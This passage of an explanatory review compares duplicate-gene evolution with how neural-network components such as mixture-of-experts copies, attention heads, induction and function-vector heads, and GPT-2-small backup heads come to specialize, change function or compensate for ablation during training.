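Engineers can also make experts differ from the start by altering the copies, but this may destroy some of what the copies inherited. Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SPRI*, tested this trade-off on a small speech model that translates English into 15 languages. They measured how diverse the experts were and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The original model, trained further without added experts, scored 19.66.

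| How the experts started | Diversity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with added noise | 2% | 18.36 |
| Copies with some weights replaced at random | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| Shan and colleagues' method | 88.02% | 22.24 |

More diverse experts translated better than plain copies, but randomly altered copies still did worse than the model without added experts. Shan and colleagues' method keeps one unaltered copy of the original block active for every token. The other experts add small corrections built from different parts of the original block's output matrix. This resembles Ohno's argument that one gene keeps the old function while its duplicate is free to change. Unlike in evolution, engineers guarantee that the original survives and choose how the other copies first differ.

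The benefit of making copies differ seems to depend on the task and the length of training. In *Enhancing Mixture-of-Experts Specialization via Cluster-Aware Upcycling* (Chu, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the larger of two image models averaged 50.3% on a set of image-recognition tests with plainly copied experts. Adapting each expert to a different cluster of inputs, along with other changes to training, raised this only to 50.8%. Replacing some of the copied weights at random lowered it to 49.8%, slightly below the 49.9% of the model without experts. But *Drop-Upcycling* (2025), which introduced that kind of replacement, found that it overtook both plain copies and copies with added noise after enough training. Longer training may give a model time to recover from the replacement and make use of the differences between experts.

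*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that the longer the original model had trained, the more slowly additional training improved the upcycled one. The paper suggests that the copied weights are already close to the best available, making it harder for the experts to diversify. If so, copies can stay alike because the original already worked well. Duplicate genes differ in this respect, since mutations continue to arise in both copies however well they work.

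### Mutation as a source of differences

Identical copies of a gene can diverge without anything first making them different, because mutations arise separately in each copy. If a particular mutation has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each copy per generation, the chance that both copies in the same genome acquire it in the same generation is one in a trillion.

Calabretta and colleagues (2000) studied neural networks that evolved instead of learning by gradient descent. They let an evolutionary algorithm duplicate modules in the network that controlled a simulated robot, and they reported that duplication helped the modules specialize in different functions. Random mutation could alter one module without altering its copy, so the researchers did not need a special step to make the two differ.

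Copies with identical weights can also do different jobs if they receive different inputs. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews networks designed so that many modules share one set of weights. The shared module tends to become a generalist that can take on different roles in different positions, much as identical genes can have different effects in different tissues. Two identical heads in the same layer cannot take on different roles this way, because they read the same residual stream.

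Duplicate genes diverge because each copy mutates independently, though the mutations often disable one of them. Exact copies in a network trained by gradient descent stay identical unless something makes them differ, such as unequal outgoing weights, noise or a router. Ordinary attention heads start out different because their weights are initialized randomly.

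## Heads that specialize or change function during training

Random starting weights make ordinary attention heads different from one another, but they don't determine any head's function. In the earlier two-head calculation, both heads grew towards the same target because there was only one function to learn. Heads can learn many functions from real text, and trained models contain heads with quite different ones.

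Heads can be specialized without having diverged. Neofunctionalization and subfunctionalization both begin with two heads that do the same job, so heads that did different work from the start fit neither definition, however specialized they become.

### A solvable model with several signals

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a task simple enough for a few equations to describe the whole course of training. Each example is a sequence of L tokens, each a vector of D numbers. Every token contains random noise, but one also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a weighted sum of a few hidden directions. These directions are the same in every example, but their weights and the position of the token with the signal change.

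Each head has a single vector k of adjustable numbers. It scores a token x by the product k·x, converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one (the standard softmax rule), and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The model then averages the outputs of its heads. When D is large, the loss for one example is

loss = Σⱼ (δⱼ − āⱼ)²,

where āⱼ is the heads' average attention to token j, and δⱼ is 1 for the relevant token and 0 for the others.

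One version of the task has two hidden directions. The signal always includes the first, with the second added in half of the examples and subtracted in the other half, so the average signal points along the first direction alone.

In the first phase of training, all the heads turn towards the average signal. The time this takes, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, does not depend on D. When this phase ends, the heads' alignments with the hidden directions still differ only by amounts of order 1/√D.

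Those small differences then grow. If the heads had exactly the same alignments, gradient descent on the average loss would keep them the same, much as in the symmetry lock. But random starting weights give each head a slight alignment with the second direction, typically about 1/√D, positive in some heads and negative in others. It grows in proportion to its size. If the growth rate is c, the alignment becomes large when

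e^(ct)/√D ≈ 1, or t ≈ (ln D)/(2c).

Sagitova and colleagues show that the time before heads specialize grows as the logarithm of D, assuming a weak average signal and small starting weights. In their simulation with D at 10,000, the heads began to learn the average signal at about time 1 and to specialize at about time 10. By the formula, raising D to 100 million would only double the time before specialization. The number of training examples required grows faster than D for learning the average signal and faster than D log D for specializing.

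The heads diverge because a head that turns towards the added version of the signal becomes worse at the subtracted version. If all the heads turned the same way, the model would do worse on half of the examples. The loss falls fastest when some heads turn one way and some the other, so they tend to split evenly. An uneven random start can put too many heads on one side, but some may cross over later. Nothing in the two-head calculation pushed the heads apart like this.

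With more hidden directions, the heads learn them in sequence, starting with the one whose weight varies most. Under the standard attention rule, each head learns a combination of directions rather than a single one. For example, one head might respond when two directions are both added, and another when the first is added and the second subtracted. When Sagitova and colleagues used images of handwritten digits as the signals, each head's vector was also a mixture of several digits.

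### What each head loses in the model

In the paper's main example, both hidden directions have strength 2. A head aligned only with the constant direction gives the relevant token an average score of 2 in every example, while noise tokens average 0. If one head instead matches the added version of the signal exactly and another matches the subtracted version, the first head's average score for the relevant token rises to 2 + 2 = 4 in the added examples and falls to 2 − 2 = 0 in the subtracted ones, the same as noise. The second head's scores are reversed.

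This arrangement fits the definition of subfunctionalization because both heads once handled all the examples, each has lost the ability to handle a different half, and the model now needs both heads. It is the ideal solution under a modified attention rule that Sagitova and colleagues propose. Under the standard rule, the heads also move to opposite sides, but each may keep some of its ability on the other half.

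As the heads specialize, each improves at one version of the signal and gets worse at the other because a single vector cannot point in both directions. This differs from the harmless damage that Force and colleagues described in genes and is closer to escape from adaptive conflict, in which one gene does two jobs imperfectly until duplication lets each copy specialize.

The same model can also produce specialized heads that never shared a function. If the signal adds and subtracts every direction equally often, the average signal is zero and the first phase does not occur. The heads go straight from random weights to different signals. A finished model might look the same in either case, so only earlier checkpoints can show whether the heads diverged from a shared function.

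### The cost of surplus heads

Standard attention weights always sum to one, so a head attends to something even when its own signal is absent. Take sequences of five tokens in which half of the examples reverse the entire signal, and a model with two heads, one for each version. In any example, one head puts all its attention on the relevant token, and the other might spread its attention evenly over the four noise tokens. The average attention is then 0.5 on the relevant token and 0.125 on each of the others, and the loss is

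0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 0.3125.

The error would be zero if the model could ignore the second head. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when the signal can appear reversed, the standard rule always leaves some error. Learning a fixed weight for each head doesn't remove this error, because the head that should be off changes from one example to the next. Two alternative rules that let a head switch off reduce it.

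Surplus heads are not always harmful, however. Sagitova and colleagues contrast their result with solvable models that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, where redundant components do no harm in the limit. In theory, then, a redundant head could resemble either a duplicate gene that upsets the proportions of gene products or one that selection does not act on, depending on the task. Their model has only one layer and no output matrices or residual stream, so it is hard to say which case is closer to a real transformer.

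### How types of head separate in a small language model

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed the 16 heads of a two-layer, attention-only language model through training. They used the refined local learning coefficient, which estimates how much information it takes to specify a head's weights.

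Consider all the settings of a head's weights, close to the current ones, that keep the loss within a small amount t of its present value while the rest of the model stays fixed. Let V(t) be the volume of these settings. Halving t leaves fewer acceptable settings, and the coefficient counts how many times the volume halves:

λ = −log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)], as t approaches zero.

If the loss rises as the square of a single weight, the acceptable range is 2√t wide. Halving t divides that width by √2, so the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as the fourth power, λ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect, λ is zero. A head that has memorized many separate phrases should therefore have a higher coefficient than one that follows a simple rule. Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by randomly perturbing the weights and measuring the average rise in loss. They cannot guarantee that the values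 are accurate, but they are more confident in the ranking of the heads.

The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering method, and the groups matched a separate classification of the heads by behaviour. Of the 16 heads, two were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token, two were induction heads, and 11 were multigram heads, which memorize common sequences of tokens, including some with gaps. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with low coefficients, and the multigram heads that had memorized the most sequences ended with the highest.

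Two heads can have similar curves without sharing a function, since they can store equal amounts of information about different things. Ablation provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 text samples, whose predictions worsened most. They did this after 8,500 and 50,000 training steps. At 8,500 steps, the two heads that later became previous-token heads were still helping to predict common short sequences, as multigram heads do. Several heads therefore had the same kind of function before they specialized, which resembles the shared phase in the solvable model. But they may have memorized different sequences, in which case they were never redundant.

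### Jobs that pass from one head to another

Some functions moved between heads during training. After 8,500 steps, one first-layer head helped to predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head performed this function instead, although it had shown no sign of it earlier. The first-layer head then mattered only for "ago" as the ending of a longer word, such as "Santiago".

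The two heads seem to have divided a function that only the first-layer head ever had in full. The first-layer head lost part of that function, and the second-layer head, which had started without that part, gained it. In subfunctionalization, both would have started with the whole function. The nearest biological equivalent would be an unrelated gene taking over some of another gene's work.

Another first-layer head changed more thoroughly. Early on, it helped to complete words like "transient" and "Fitzgerald" and comparisons like "more … than". By the end, a second-layer head had taken over the comparisons, and the first-layer head mattered mostly for closing brackets and quotation marks. It seems to have begun supplying information to a second-layer head that specializes in brackets. When Wang and colleagues cut the bracket head off from the output of the first-layer multigram heads,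 the model became worse at closing nested brackets. The same intervention had little effect on unnested brackets by the end of training.

This comes close to neofunctionalization, because one head gained a new function while a second performed the first head's old one. In gene duplication, however, the other copy has the old function all along. Here the second head apparently acquired it later, and two snapshots aren't enough to tell whether it did so before the first head lost it. The two heads may also have overlapped undetected, because a list of the 1,000 worst-affected tokens omits weaker contributions.

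The model's two induction heads are a better candidate for a divided function. They ended training with nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Ablating that head hurt the model's predictions most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, while ablating the other hurt them most on less syntactic patterns.

The heads formed several thousand steps apart, and the one that favours code came second. The split between them would be subfunctionalization if both had once handled both kinds of pattern equally well and each had then lost one, but the second head may instead have learned from the outset what the first did badly. Singh and colleagues saw a hint of this in their small model, where two later heads were nearly perfect at copying the two labels that the strongest head handled poorly.

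To decide between these histories, researchers would have to ablate each head alone and both together, on code and on prose, at a series of checkpoints. Subfunctionalization would require a fall in both the older head's contribution on code and the newer head's contribution on prose. The existing measurements show that the heads have partly different specialities, but not that either has lost part of its earlier function.

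### Induction heads that take up a new function

The clearest change of function in larger models involves function-vector heads. If a prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, and then gives one more word, a language model can often supply the opposite. Function-vector heads write a vector into the residual stream that represents the task (here, giving opposites), regardless of the particular words. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

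Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score measures the head's attention on repeated random tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' test. For the function-vector score, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

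In the fully trained models, few of the top 2% of heads by induction score were also in the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap between the two groups, and the rest had 5% to 15%. Yet the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

Part of the reason may be how the heads develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads' induction and function-vector scores across eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had earlier had induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended up as induction heads had low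 function-vector scores throughout, so the reverse change did not occur.

This change resembles neofunctionalization more closely than the other changes in trained language models described here. Several heads performed induction, then some took up a new function while others kept performing induction. The average induction score of the strongest induction heads rose early, then stayed level or fell only slightly.

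The new function also contributes to the model's performance. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated function-vector heads, accuracy fell substantially on 19 tasks taught by examples in the prompt, even when they spared the heads with high induction scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads on how much a longer context improves the prediction of ordinary text.

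Similar induction scores suggest that the heads were redundant early on, but confirming this would take joint ablations at the early checkpoints. There is also no evidence that redundancy made the change possible, as it does in Ohno's argument, where one gene can change because its duplicate does the original work. A direct test would be to train a model in which only one head can perform induction. If that head kept performing induction while similar heads in ordinary models changed function, redundancy would probably be what allows a head to change. If it became a function-vector head anyway, Ohno's explanation would not apply. Yin and Steinhardt suggest a related experiment in which induction heads are removed during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads.

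Yin and Steinhardt also consider two interpretations of the change. They favour the first, in which induction is a stepping stone that a head stops using once it has developed the more effective mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. In the second, the heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention has to serve more purposes. Yin and Steinhardt object that function-vector heads with low induction scores are also important, which would be surprising if heads mattered because they combined the two functions. But the objection isn't conclusive, because under the second interpretation a head with a low induction score may still be doing some induction.

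Force and colleagues pointed out that when a duplicate gene gains a new function and keeps the old one, the other copy becomes dispensable. If function-vector heads can still perform induction, the dedicated induction heads may likewise be partly dispensable.

### When a falling score hides a lasting function

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives a reason to be cautious about falling induction scores. It identified induction heads in three models, both when the ability first formed and at the end of training. Of the heads that qualified at either point, only 29% to 33% qualified at both. If the two sets were equal in size, about half of the early heads still qualified at the end.

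Some of the early heads stopped contributing to induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. They no longer qualified as induction heads by the usual score, but ablating them as a group still damaged induction, probably because finding the earlier occurrence is one of its steps. Their attention had changed more than their function, so inferring a new function from the change in attention would repeat the mistake Birchler warns about, in which biologists infer a new function from a change in gene expression.

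A function-vector head with a falling induction score could likewise still contribute to induction in a way the score doesn't capture. To rule this out, researchers would have to ablate the head at an early and a late checkpoint and measure how much the model's induction performance drops each time.

The turnover also shows that a model can keep an ability after a particular head stops contributing to it. In the two-head calculation, training restored the total contribution after damage but not the original split between the heads. In these models, newly recruited heads may similarly make up for those that stop contributing.

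### Heads that descend from the same head

The heads in these studies started from separate random weights, but some models contain heads that were copied from other heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a model that began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle. After each duplication, the copies trained independently. Copied heads in different layers receive different versions of the residual stream, so they can diverge without any added noise.

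Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished model descended from heads that were already good at induction in the early stages. Duplication spread induction across many layers, and the descendants kept that function. Ablating the top induction heads did more harm to this model than to one trained at full depth from the start.

These heads are the closest match to duplicate genes that keep their original function. But Kapl and colleagues started with the strongest final heads and traced them backwards, which tends to select lineages that kept the function. To measure how often copies lose induction or take on another function, researchers would need to follow every copy of an early induction head forwards.

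### A head that takes up its job late

A head can also acquire an important function long after other heads start to influence the same prediction. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters, on the task that Gong and colleagues used. In this task, a sentence mentions "Mary" once and "John" twice, and the correct continuation is "Mary".

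For a time early in training, all three models tended to give the repeated name, "John", a higher score than the right name. In the smallest model, the share of prompts on which the right name scored higher fell to 32% at step 2,000, then rose to almost 100%. The model's general ability to predict text improved throughout. The same dip occurred in nine other training runs at this size.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two abilities that develop at different times. At the low point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name into the prediction, but the head that would later do most to suppress that name was still almost inactive. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name shifted the models' predictions towards the correct name.

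In the smallest model, this suppression head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the low point. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. In the finished model, replacing the head's output with an average lowered the right name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13. The model still scored the right name higher on 78% of prompts, so other components must also help.

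Dahiya and Blondin then tested whether the head's late development had held the model back. They took the head's query, key, value and output matrices from the finished model and put them into the same head in the model at the low point, leaving everything else unchanged. The table gives the average lead of the right name over the repeated one, which is negative when the model prefers the repeated name.

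| Model size (parameters) | Lead at the low point | Lead with the mature head | Share of the eventual improvement | Prompts with the right name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% | 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% | 81% |

One mature head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models, so the rest of the early network must already have supplied much of the information that the head uses. The early models mainly lacked the head's ability to use that information, although the remaining gap shows that other parts had yet to develop too. Why copying comes first is still an open question. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only after the model has started to promote the repeated name, or that the order may reflect the training data.

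The evidence shows only that the suppression head specialized late, which is not enough to make it a case of neofunctionalization. Dahiya and Blondin tracked its attention to the repeated name and its effect on that name's score. Those measurements cannot show whether the head previously had another function or whether a second head kept that function afterwards. There is also no sign that it was once one of the copying heads, whose effect it opposes.

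Two separately trained GPT-2 models developed in a similar order. Early in training, information about the repeated name already pushed them towards the wrong answer, while the head that later became the suppressor had almost no effect. However, Dahiya and Blondin established the role of copying heads only in the three Pythia models. A different head became the suppressor in each GPT-2 model. Suppression seems to recur across training runs, but which head performs it probably depends on chance differences between them.

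## Backup heads as partial copies

A backup head contributes little to a task while the primary heads are working and much more after researchers ablate them. The best-studied backup heads are in GPT-2-small and help the model choose between "Mary" and "John", the same task in which the suppression head develops late.

### How GPT-2-small finds the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2-small predicts "Mary" after text that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such examples, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 heads by working backwards from the prediction. At each stage, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, let the change reach only the component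 they were studying, and measured how much the right name's lead shrank.

The 26 heads carry out three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads supply the same information by another route, with help from previous-token heads.
2. At the last word, "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pass on information that steers later heads away from that name.
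3. Name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

Three name movers, the primary heads for this task, do most of the third step. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average, they give 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's early vector for a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into scores for the next word. For each primary head, the same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

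Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's losses when it is wrong.

### What changes when the primaries are gone

Wang and colleagues ablated all three primary heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Gong and colleagues set the outputs to zero instead, and the lead fell by 11%, which is the drop of 0.28 from 2.57 mentioned earlier.

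To find what was making up the difference, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that now favoured "Mary" over "John". They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and no other known role in the task. They call this cut-off arbitrary, so the number of backups has no special meaning.

Gong and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution, which is how much its output raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John", excluding its influence on later components.

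| | Intact model | Primaries ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Lead of the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the lead because other parts of the model contribute too.)

The backups gained 1.11, but the other heads gained slightly more, 1.17. As a group, the other heads had favoured "John" before the ablation, and afterwards they no longer did. The negative name movers partly explain this. Wang and colleagues found that both pushed against the right name less after the ablation, and one, head 10.7, began to push towards it.

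Individual backups change modestly. The direct contribution of head 10.6 rises from 0.07 to 0.21, while the primaries contribute an average of 0.84 each in the intact model. The backups also respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues weakened the primaries by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

To test whether this response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the primaries while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The lead fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could respond. The model had made up for about 2.24 of the primaries' 2.52, so preventing the backups from responding undid about a quarter of the recovery. This is only a rough estimate of the backups' share of the recovery, because other components can also compensate for the frozen backups.

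Ablating only the eight backups lowers the lead by 0.30, about as much as ablating only the primaries. Ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, or 1.9 times the 0.67 expected from their separate effects. So although the primaries contribute more in the intact model, the lead does not depend on them any more than on the backups.

### Finding a backup before it is needed

The score that Gong and colleagues devised for finding backups compares the effect of ablating a head when the primaries are present with its effect when they are absent. Suppose the intact model gives word i the probability pᵢ, and ablating the head changes that word's score by vᵢ. The size of the effect is

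E = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over many prompts. A change that raises every word's score equally has a size of zero, since it leaves the probabilities as they were. The head's score is then

E (primaries ablated) − E (primaries present).

Suppose the model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each. If ablating a head lowers the score of "Mary" by 0.2 when the primaries are present, E is 0.01. If ablating it lowers that score by 0.6 when they are absent, E is 0.09, and the head's score is the difference, 0.08. A head whose ablation lowers the score of "Mary" by 0.6 in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, because the primaries make no difference to its effect.

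A small formula, simplified from Gong and colleagues' proof, shows why measurements on the intact model can miss a dormant backup. Let q be 1 when the primaries work and 0 when they do not, and let b be the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The right name's lead is

q + (1 − q)b.

When q is 1, the lead is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, so it looks just like an irrelevant head with the same activity. When q is 0, the lead equals b, and ablating the backup reduces the lead to 0.

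The backups in GPT-2-small are only partly dormant, so measurements on the intact model can help identify them. If we rank heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a known backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time. The best of the gradient-based methods that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact model raises this to 67%. Measuring effects only after ablating the primaries gives 76%, and their score, which compares the model before and after that ablation, gives 94%. But the eight highest-scoring heads include only four of the eight known backups. Two other measurements on the intact model do about as well as the score. One is how closely the size of a head's output varies with the sizes of the primaries' outputs, which gives 93%. The other is how strongly the head attends to "Mary", which gives 96%, but using it requires already knowing what the backups do.

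The 94% may also overstate how well the score works, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the same primaries. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that contribute little even though they attend to "Mary" and have matrices that copy names. Five heads qualified, three of them known backups. The score ranked heads from this list above others 98% of the time, compared with 44% for single ablation.

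### Tests beyond the known backups

Documented labels for backup heads exist only for this task in GPT-2-small, so Gong and colleagues needed a different test for other models. In eight models from six families, they took the four strongest induction heads as primaries and used the score to choose ten more heads. They ablated all fourteen and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated random tokens. In seven of the models, the damage was 1.9 to 6.6 times as great as when the ten extra heads were chosen at random, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was 22 times as great.

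This shows that the score finds heads relevant to induction, but not that those heads are dormant. In three of the eight models, choosing the ten heads that caused the most damage when ablated individually worked better than using the score. If ablating a head on its own causes damage, that head already contributes to the intact model, as the weaker induction heads do in Singh and colleagues' small transformer.

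Gong and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts how much each head in GPT-2-small helps the model recover. They ablated four groups of primaries, using three forms of prompt for each. The correlation between a head's score and its contribution to the recovery was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It was also weak for the name movers, at 0.20. The score is therefore much better at identifying the known backups than at predicting how much a head will compensate.

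### Recovery without a second head

Self-repair also occurs in other tasks, but much of it does not come from backup heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

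They also found a different kind of compensation in the later MLP layers, which often lower the score of the most likely word but lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the word is missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain why this looks like repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and later MLP layers respond by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 appears to have recovered, although nothing has taken over the head's function.

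McGrath and colleagues estimate that in the middle layers the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score. Other attention layers did more of the compensating when the ablation was early in the network, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from neurons that suppressed the word less.

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They define

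self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the score.

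They found self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention heads or neurons come afterwards to compensate. The only step left is normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length before the model computes its scores. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the right word's score is

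(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

With an old score of 10, a contribution of 0.5 and S/S′ equal to 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The score falls by 38% less than the head's contribution, even though no component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the average effect of normalization is around 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers. They consider this figure rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

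Much of the compensation by neurons comes from a few of them. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons responsible vary. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so the head had no regular backup comparable to a duplicate gene.

Normalization explains less of the backups' behaviour in the "Mary" and "John" task. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization factor at its value in the intact model, the known backups kept 81% of the growth in their effect. Most of that growth therefore comes from changes in the heads or in the components that read their output.

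### What a backup has in common with a primary

The eight backups differ considerably in what they attend to. They also differ in which primaries they can respond to, since a head can respond only to heads in earlier layers. The first two columns of this table come from Wang and colleagues, and the third follows from the order of the layers.

| Backup | Main target of its attention in the intact model | Primaries it can respond to |
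|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | "Mary", like a primary | None |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary", like a primary | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 10.2 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.2 | The first "John" | All three |
| 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | All three |

Rushing and Nanda place the primaries in earlier layers than the backups, but only backup heads 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three primaries. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 receive exactly the same input whether or not the primaries work, so their outputs cannot change. Normalization or later components might increase the effect of those outputs, but the two heads are better described as spare capacity than as backups that switch on.

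Backup heads partly resemble name movers in their attention. Gong and colleagues found that the backups give an average of 19% of their attention to "Mary", compared with 3% for other heads. Wang and colleagues found a figure of 59% for name movers.

The backups' outputs vary in the same way. Four of them mostly copy "Mary", as the primaries do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names, so they do little to favour one over the other. Head 11.2 mainly copies "John" in the intact model but favours "Mary" after the primaries are removed.

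An experiment by Rushing and Nanda suggests that some of these differences come from the heads' inputs. When they gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the primaries read, the backups began to move names too. The backups could already do this, but something added to the stream between the primaries and the backups normally stopped them. Two genes can differ in a similar way if they make interchangeable proteins but are active under different conditions.

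The evidence about weights is less direct. Gong and colleagues' second list shows that the value and output matrices of at least three known backups can copy names. But very different matrices can do this, so the result shows a similar effect rather than similar weights. Comparing the matrices directly would be a stricter test.

The yeast protein Gal1 can partly stand in for Gal3 because both descend from a protein that did both jobs. A backup head can also partly stand in for a primary head, but it is a partial copy only in function, because the heads of GPT-2-small started from separate random weights. Even closely matching weights would therefore not be evidence of common descent in the way that similar gene sequences are.

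### Why training does not remove the backups

A perfectly dormant backup should not last in a model trained with weight decay, unless it has some other use. As long as the primaries work, changing b in the formula does not affect the right name's lead, so the gradient does not maintain the backup's ability, and weight decay would gradually shrink the weights responsible for it.

Real backups may survive because they are useful even when the primaries work. In the intact model, the eight backups add 0.57 to the right name's lead, and ablating them lowers that lead by 0.30. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2-small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, so additional heads have plenty of room to reduce the loss. An organism may likewise keep two copies of a gene because it needs more product than one can make. But this doesn't explain why the backups contribute more when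 the primaries are missing.

Backups may also be needed on other inputs. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but they point out that parts can look redundant when researchers examine only one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups move names in more varied text, but they don't report how often. If a head uses the same weights to move names in both settings, training cannot remove its backup ability without harming its performance on other text, as with entangled gene functions. To test this, researchers could train a backup to stop moving names in the "Mary" and "John" sentences, then check whether it performs worse on other text.

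Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads, since it would give a backup a useful gradient whenever a primary was off, much as random failures make a second copy worth keeping in Seoane's model. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any form of dropout, which shows that it can arise without dropout. They consider the dropout explanation disproved, but they ablated whole layers in a different model, and much of the recovery came from neurons that suppressed the answer less, so dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2-small. Training the same model with and without dropout and repeating the joint ablations would test this more directly.

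McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that gradient descent may sometimes damage a component during training, which would make a spare useful even without dropout. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

Rushing and Nanda propose that self-repair may be a side effect of how the model builds up its prediction. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft prediction, and many components act to reduce its remaining error. A later head that can move names does so if the stream still indicates that a name is needed. In support, they describe a head in GPT-2-medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input. They also acknowledge evidence against the hypothesis, such as their anecdotal observation that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

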